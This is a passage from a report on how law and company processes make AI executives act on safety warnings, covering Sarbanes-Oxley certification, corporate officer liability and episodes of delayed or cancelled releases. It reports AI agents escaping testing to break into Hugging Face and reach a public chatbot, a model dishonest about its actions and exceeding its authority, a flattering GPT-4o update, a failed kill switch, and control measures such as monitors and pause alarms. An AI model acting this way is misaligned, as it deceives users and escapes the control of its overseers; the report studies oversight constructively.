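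The form does much less to punish inaction. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders have the right to sue directors, so members of the public cannot sue over it. Delaware's statute lets stockholders enforce the duty to balance profit against other interests if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported a price of about $99 on Anthropic's first day of trading, so about 20,000 shares would be enough. An investment fund could easily afford that, but few individuals could.

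Those stockholders would also have to overcome the statute's protection for directors' balancing decisions. It covers any such decision by directors who are informed and have no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. A failure to balance the interests also doesn't count as bad faith unless the company's charter says so. However, a director who ignored a warning has made no decision for the statute to protect.

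Anthropic's ownership structure may make such suits less necessary and less likely to succeed. The founders have 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If those four directors are independent of the chief executive, they can discipline him themselves, and a court would probably let them decide whether the company should sue him, as happened at McDonald's.

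The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An employee whose report reaches this committee has put both directors on notice, and neither of them works for the company's chief executive.

### Directors who ignore an auditor

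Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took charge of the US Office of Personnel Management in 2025, claimed in October 2026 that directors who ignore auditors risk personal liability. He was right that a risk exists. An audit report is a clear red flag, and it removes one of the stockholders' usual difficulties, which is establishing what the directors knew.

But directors can disagree with an auditor. If an auditor recommends a second monitor that no law requires, and the board discusses it, gets advice and rejects the monitor as too expensive, a court will very probably leave the decision alone. However, Delaware does not let directors knowingly break the law because the fine is cheaper than complying. If the auditor finds that the company is breaking the law, the directors have to fix the problem or get good advice that the auditor is wrong.

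Kupor's warning therefore applies best to directors who receive a report of a breach and do nothing. Even they would benefit from insurance and from the procedural hurdles that ended the McDonald's case. The White House accord could make the warning more relevant, because it calls for companies to send auditors' reports to a board committee.

It would not help with the missing monitor until an auditor found that it was missing. In the hypothetical case, only the three signers have received a warning.

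### What listed companies' executives certify

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports to investors. The act applies to listed companies, and most large AI developers are now listed or owned by a listed company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. OpenAI had not listed by early December, though The Korea Times reported that investors expected it to be the next major listing.

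Under section 302 of the Act, both executives certify in each quarterly and annual report that:

- they have reviewed the report and, as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important;
- the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
- they are responsible for the controls that bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated whether these work;
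- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers.

Section 906 adds a second, shorter certificate and makes it a crime to sign it falsely. An executive who signs knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For willful violations, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

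Neither section requires an executive to certify that an AI safeguard works. Most of the controls concern financial reporting, such as checks that stop a company from miscounting its revenue. The sections cover safety indirectly, through what the company tells investors about it. If a company stated in a quarterly report that a monitor was running and the chief executive knew it was off, his certificate could be false, provided the monitor mattered enough to investors.

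A company can also mislead investors by describing an existing problem as something that might happen. In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Staff warned senior executives about the consequences of disclosing it, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that investors could sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

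That case is a warning for AI companies, which now publish long lists of risks. Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 pages to risks, including the possibility that its models might resist being shut down (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A general disclosure that safeguards may fail would not necessarily protect an executive who knew that one had already failed.

Anthropic's prospectus included its third-quarter results, so its executives' first certificates should come with the annual report for 2026. They may already have taken on stricter liability by signing the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the directors and executives who signed it over any materially untrue statement, without proving that the signers knew it was untrue. Signers other than the company can escape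 liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Signing an internal release document does not place that burden of proof on the signer.

In the three-signer case, these rules would bind only the chief executive, and only if the company is listed. The release document is not a report to investors, so his difficulty would start at the end of the quarter, when he had to certify such a report and already knew about the monitor. The safety officer and the head of product do not certify the report, though some companies ask managers to confirm facts internally before the chief executive signs. If either of them gave him a false confirmation, the company could discipline them, and he would have a good defence if he had relied on it with no reason to doubt it.

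### Whether certification changed behaviour

Cohen, Dey and Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), compared how US companies made their profits look better before and after the Act. After 2002, companies relied less on accounting adjustments and more on real business decisions, such as cutting spending to reach a profit target. Executives seem to have avoided the methods most likely to get them into trouble. The study cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the rest of the Act or the scandals that led to it.

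In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that the certifications had no significant effect on share prices. This suggests that investors paid little attention to them, perhaps because they already knew which companies to distrust.

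Prosecutors have struggled to use the criminal penalties because they must prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed similar rules for critical AI safety controls in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). These rules could include regular independent audits and regulatory scrutiny of material weaknesses. They would at least make someone check whether the monitor was on before certifying that it was. The evidence from accounting suggests that executives would also look for ways around the certificate. An executive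 might keep the monitor running but let it check fewer conversations, so the certificate should also cover how well the monitor works.

### The suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman

California's suit against OpenAI does not name any executive. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Californian lawyers use "Does" for defendants they may identify later, so the state could still add an executive.

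The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Adding an executive as a defendant would be harder than suing the company. Under California's unfair competition law, the state generally has to show that an individual personally took part in the unlawful practice, and holding a senior job is not enough. The state requests a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total could be large if a court counted every user or every misleading statement separately.

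The court order that California wants may be the more important threat to executives. Bonta has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that an order to a company also binds the officers responsible for its affairs, and that officers who know of the order can be guilty of contempt if they don't do what is in their power to obey it. If a judge ordered the company in the invented case to keep its monitor running, all three signers would have a personal reason to reply to the engineer.

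Florida named Sam Altman as a defendant when it sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities as the other defendants and describes claims that include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state accuses the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It also accuses the company of knowingly releasing a dangerous product and marketing it aggressively, so the case is about much more than a failure to act.

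Private claimants have also relied on what executives did, rather than what they failed to do. A complaint on behalf of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, alleges that Altman "personally directed the reckless strategy" of rushing a product to release (version posted by Tech Justice Law, 2025). The wording reflects the usual rule that an officer is liable for the company's wrongs only if he took part in them.

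California has a wider rule that better fits the inactive chief executive. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the state's Supreme Court held that directors can be personally liable if they knew, or should have known, of a danger under their control and unreasonably failed to act. A woman had told her housing association that her home needed better outdoor lighting because of crime in the area. The association did not provide it and ordered her to disconnect lights she had installed herself. An intruder then attacked her.

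The chief executive in the invented case had been told of a danger he could remove with one instruction. He is probably also a director, so the rule could apply to him directly. The head of product controls the service, and the safety officer may have the authority to order a repair, but a court would first have to extend the rule to officers who are not on the board. Any of the three could be liable only if someone suffered harm and could show that the missing monitor caused it. If a terrorist used the model, the defendants would argue that he could have found the same help elsewhere.

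### Convicting executives who had the power to act

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the executive knew about it. Three cases established the doctrine's scope.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped mislabelled and weak medicines. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted its president, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four because he had a responsible share in the transaction and was better placed than the public to prevent the harm.

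*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the head of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff to deal with it, but inspectors found more rodents a few months later. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

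The sentences were heavier in the DeCoster case. Austin DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government accepted this, but the judge found they had known about poor conditions on the farms. He sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the prison terms two to one in 2016.

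This doctrine would fit the three-signer case well. The chief executive could have the monitor restored or the model withdrawn, so his silence would be enough to convict him. The head of product runs the service and would be in a similar position. The safety officer would have a defence if he could neither order a repair nor withdraw the model, although prosecutors would ask why he had not gone to the board. None of them could avoid liability by blaming the others, because the test is what each had the power to do.

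### Why the doctrine does not reach AI safety

The doctrine applies only where there is an underlying crime. Food and drug law makes it a misdemeanor to ship adulterated products, whatever the seller intended, and the courts then decide which individuals share responsibility for that offence. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois impose civil penalties on companies, so prosecutors have no offence to attribute to an executive over a missing monitor. There are a few exceptions, such as AI systems that count as medical devices, which already fall under food and drug law.

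To extend the doctrine to AI safety, legislators would need to:

- make it an offence for a company to run a model without a safeguard that the law requires;
- specify that prosecutors need not prove intent;
- cover any officer with the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, as the federal Clean Water Act does by naming "any responsible corporate officer";
- provide a defence for an officer who lacked the power to correct it.

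Legislators should also define the most important safeguards in the statute itself. If the offence consisted only of breaking the company's own framework, executives could protect themselves by writing a weaker one. Legislators could choose civil penalties instead of prison, since a California appeals court has used the doctrine to hold officers liable for civil penalties over a leaking underground fuel tank.

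Opponents say it is unfair to punish someone for a violation he did not know about and did not intend. The chief executive of a large AI company can't personally check thousands of software settings, and someone far below him can change one by mistake. He may also respond to the threat of prison by delaying useful releases or demanding excessive paperwork. Good candidates for safety officer might turn the job down because it would expose them to prosecution for other people's mistakes.

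Supporters reply that executives accept these jobs voluntarily, are paid well for them, and can set up systems that catch mistakes. The public can't inspect a model's safeguards any more than a shopper could inspect Park's warehouse. This is a good argument for fines or for banning someone from running an AI company, but a weaker one for prison, which should require some personal fault.

The objection has little force against the chief executive in the hypothetical case, because he knew. A narrower statute could cover only officers who receive a credible report that a required safeguard is missing and who have the power to restore it or withdraw the model. They would commit an offence if they did neither within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. The statute would not punish anyone for an unreported fault. It would tempt executives to leave messages unopened, so the time limit should run from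 when the report reaches the officer through the company's formal channel, whether or not he reads it.

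## What happened when AI releases were questioned, delayed or withdrawn

An executive warned about a model can hold the model back, overrule the person who gave the warning, or do nothing. AI companies seldom disclose which of these happened. The eight episodes in the table became public through company statements, journalists and former employees.

| Episode | Who raised the concern | Who could halt it | Who decided | What happened, and how long it took | Rule changed afterwards |
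|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee, after the test had started | Joint safety board | Microsoft | The test went ahead | None announced |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic's safety team | Chief executive and RSO | Amodei | Release after nearly a week of extra tests | None announced |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers, then users | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Release, then withdrawal starting three days later | Testers' impressions can block a launch |
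| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Not public | Chief executive and RSO | Anthropic | Held back from February to June, with a limited release in April | None announced |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, with the largest run on hold for longer | Unresolved alarms lead to a pause after 30 minutes |
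| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | OpenAI, after an agent reached a public chatbot | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Pause until the company was confident of a fix | Safety documents for training runs, as a proposal |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's leadership or the SSC | OpenAI | Cancelled shortly before an October launch | None announced |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Not public | Chief executive | Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks | 14-day wait before new models help build successors |

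Where the table lists only a company as the decision-maker, public accounts attribute the decision to the company as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic both tend to announce such decisions using "we", so outsiders can't tell whether a safety officer, a chief executive or a board committee made the final decision.

### Two releases that went ahead

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some Bing users in India. Microsoft did not wait for the required approval from the two companies' joint safety board. According to Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025, OpenAI's independent directors found out by chance, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Sam Altman had not mentioned the test.

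Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it knew about the test.

The safety board had a formal veto, but Microsoft ran the service and could start the test without asking. The employee in the hallway could not stop the test, but told the directors something their chief executive had not.

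In April 2025, before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, some of its expert testers said the new version seemed to behave slightly oddly. The automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update, which praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts.

OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28, after a weekend of complaints. In a May 2 review, the company called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's impression.

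That rule helps an employee who notices a problem before anyone has built a test for it, though it does not give her a veto.

### Anthropic's earlier delays

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model due for release within days, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. After nearly a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

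Escalation worked here much as it is meant to under a safety framework. Staff identified a specific danger, the company had already planned how to respond to it, and the person with the power to halt the release listened. But the delay was short because the tests went well. It is harder to know what Amodei would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger and new safeguards had taken three months to build.

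Amodei had accepted a longer delay in 2022, when he decided not to release the first version of Claude after Anthropic finished training it. He worried about the consequences, including a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In that account, the worry was Amodei's own, so the episode is better evidence of his judgment than of how he treats objections from staff.

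Claude Mythos is a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview version only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

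When Anthropic announced the preview, it said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company deserves credit for being more cautious than its rules required, but this also means that an employee could not have used the policy to demand the restriction.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and the delays they caused.

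On August 7, OpenAI also determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required, and informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case in the table of a written framework leading to a slowdown.

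OpenAI also introduced a rule that reverses the usual burden of proof. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to persuade an executive first.

The rule covers only training and testing in which capable models use tools, and other uses of Astra with tools. Only an alarm from the monitoring system starts the 30-minute period, so an engineer who notices a fault herself cannot start it. If a similar rule had covered employees' reports in the invented case of the three signers, the model would have been taken down that afternoon unless someone could show that the monitor was working.

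OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic believed its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The stronger controls did not catch everything. In late September, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models because an agent working on a search task had used a gap in its internet restrictions to get answers from a public chatbot. The company set no date for resuming, but made it conditional on being confident that it had fixed the problem (The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026)). A condition is better than a date for an employee who thinks the repair is inadequate, because she can argue that the company has not met it. It would help her more if OpenAI had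 also said who had to be confident.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it follows people's intentions, and was not always honest with users about what it had done.

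Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to balance the risk that an overly cautious model gives up when a task becomes difficult against the risk that an overly persistent one goes beyond what the user authorised. In a statement to CBS News, she said GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

In 2025, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. In 2026, OpenAI gave up a model because it behaved badly in some respects, even though it was better in one commercially valuable respect. This suggests the company now takes such problems more seriously. However, the decision doesn't fully test the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o, because this time the staff had poor test results as well as their impressions.

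OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It is less clear who accepted them and stopped the launch. Jain spoke for the company, but either the leadership or the Safety and Security Committee could have made the decision. If the leadership made it, management listened to its specialists, but if the committee had to force it, employees would have evidence that an independent body is willing to overrule the chief executive.

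The decision concerned the release to customers. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026)). A model judged not safe enough to release can therefore still be available to staff, so an employee worried about internal use would have to raise that separately.

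Outside pressure was also unusually strong that week. Executives from OpenAI and other AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Florida was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without more safeguards. OpenAI might have made the same decision under less pressure, but this episode is not evidence that it would have.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, approved of the company's decision to take more time. In an interview carried by WBOI, she added that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so every company improvises and weighs the evidence a little differently. Objecting is therefore harder for an AI researcher, who may have to argue about what the limits should be, than for an aircraft mechanic, who can point to a measurement outside the permitted range.

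### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic also described its decision collectively when it postponed its next training run from November to January. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He did not say who proposed the delay or whether anyone opposed it.

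The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later phases of training anyway. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the new run begin, and that the company kept releasing products, including two models on November 9.

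The same commentary gives a good reason to believe that a delay took place. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Another LessWrong commenter expected a whistleblower to come forward if Anthropic were using the pause to hide that it was racing ahead. That is plausible because many employees would know, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against investors. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's promise themselves, so the public is relying on its staff to do so.

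For 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use the model for research into making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and described Anthropic's shorter wait as an experiment that the company might extend.

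Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. If an employee sees a colleague use a new model on the fourth day for a project that could count as either safety or capability research, she would need to know who settles such cases.

The wait mainly benefits staff by giving them time to find and raise problems. Someone who discovers a problem in the second week can raise it before the model has helped to build anything else. Anthropic could make the rule much stronger by extending the wait automatically when a qualified employee objects.

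### Employees who left OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its new models. He resigned in autumn 2026, after more than three years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company springs from one launch to the next" (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where careful planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

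Robinson's job gave him a close view of each release, but writing a safety report is different from approving a launch. He thought he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and gave examples including a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an agent.

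In November, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards that partly meets what Robinson wanted. OpenAI described several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can still limit the harm, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. It did not present the account as a reply to Robinson. He had also complained about culture, and staff at a company that adds safety reviews can still feel that they must finish them before the next launch.

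In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

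OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished dissent, enforced a reasonable rule or did some of both.

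After OpenAI dismissed them, the researchers wrote to its board members, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. They urged the company to let independent monitors work inside it and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not rehire the researchers, but it replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable.

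The case shows a gap in legal protection, because SB 53 does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when the company has hired it. A researcher who is unsure how much she may tell an evaluator should get permission in writing.

### The July letter and the November warnings

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. This made it easier for people with different views of the danger to sign, so the number of signers does not show how many wanted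 to stop anything.

A count made soon after publication found 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

Many senior people signed, including Amodei, Jain and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Several of these signers had far more power over their own company's models than an ordinary employee has. They wrote that they were asking the government to act because competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Altman responded to the same problem in September by telling OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

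Axios reported much blunter warnings on November 24. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

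An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned the delay to its next training run. Neither spokesperson explained what an employee should do if she thinks a particular model should not exist.

According to Mills, the companies were also debating whether to keep their best models for internal use only, which a veto over public releases would not cover. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

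The warnings quickly reached Congress. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Staff who speak to a journalist can get a political response within hours, but that response doesn't oblige their employer to do anything about a model.

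### Whether staff pressure changes company decisions

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that staff objections work remarkably well given the modest effort put into them. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak publicly. He thinks this works partly because many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear that their staff will start to see them as villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He adds that events now move too fast to wait for governments.

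The argument about hiring is convincing, and Amodei supports it with his experience as an employer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

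Pressure led OpenAI to change how it treated departing staff. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company could cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Staff were angry, and OpenAI dropped the policy within about a week. The policy was easy to understand and affected every employee personally, and the company lost little by ending it.

Wiblin's main example is less encouraging. In October 2026, Anthropic drew heavy criticism for a draft federal law that it had circulated privately. The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. It also seemed designed to take the power to halt a model away from the states. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state law. But according to Wiblin,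 the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and had not offered to let them halt a model, which was the power that mattered most to him.

Resignations have an even weaker record. Eight OpenAI employees known for their concerns about safety had left by May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One was Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very advanced AI and complained that it struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI responded by closing the team and spreading its work across other research groups. An employee who resigns is free to speak but loses access to the models and the meetings where colleagues discuss them.

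In November 2023, a staff protest at OpenAI worked against oversight by overriding the board's formal authority over the chief executive. The board had removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned, and he was back within days.

Staff pressure therefore pushes a company towards whatever most employees want. That may be more safety, but it may also be a popular leader, a successful launch or a higher share price. Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed the letter, which put them in a small minority on that occasion.

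The changes of 2026 are hard to attribute to employees because so much else happened at the same time. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra led to its August pause. By late November, Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals had also faced further incidents, lawsuits and pressure from politicians. Employees' warnings may have made executives more willing to act, but the incidents alone could have prompted the changes.

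Wiblin is right that staff can influence a company, especially on policies that many employees understand and that stay open to debate for weeks. This is much harder when one engineer discovers a missing safeguard, because she can't quickly organise a large number of colleagues and the details may be too sensitive to publish. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few specialists changed the outcome without needing a public campaign, because they could reach the chief executive directly and he took them seriously.

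### What the public record leaves out

The most successful objections probably never become public, because a company that fixes a fault before launch has no reason to announce it. The public learned of the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet because a journalist wrote about it, and of the doubts about GPT-4o because the launch went badly enough for OpenAI to publish a review. Judging only by well-known cases would make objections seem less effective than they are.

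Many failed objections are missing too. A manager may overrule a tester and release a model that then causes no visible harm, so nobody investigates. Because both kinds of case are missing, nobody outside the companies can estimate how often an objection succeeds, even by counting the episodes in the table.

People who leave and speak publicly are not a random sample of employees, and neither are the volunteers in AIWI's survey. Those who leave may be more worried than their colleagues, or better able to afford losing a salary. Mills's sources are not a random sample either. Their warnings are good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but not of how many staff agree with them.

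A company's account can be accurate and still omit the disagreement that led to a decision. OpenAI's August statement lists the stronger barriers the company built between its models and the internet after the break-in, but does not cover whether any researcher had asked for them in the spring. The main lesson would be that OpenAI needed a better way to handle warnings if someone had asked and a manager had refused, or that the staff had missed the danger if nobody had asked.

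Companies could fill some of these gaps without naming anyone. For each major release, they could record how many reviewers objected, how senior they were, and whether the company delayed the launch, added a safeguard or went ahead unchanged. An outside evaluator could check the records and publish the totals once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which should make this possible. But according to thezvi, neither company has yet given evaluators all the access it promised.

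## How sharing responsibility among several signers affects whether anyone acts

Companies publish too little about internal objections to compare releases that had one signer with releases that had three, so the available evidence is indirect and comes from theory and from experiments on other groups of people. Before a release, the main issue is how many signers must object to stop it. Once a model is running and a safeguard fails, the issue is whether any signer acts, and a rule that works well for launches can work badly for these failures.

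### How many objections it should take to stop a release

Suppose three signers review every release separately. Each has a 0.6 probability of spotting the danger in a dangerous release and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm about a safe one.

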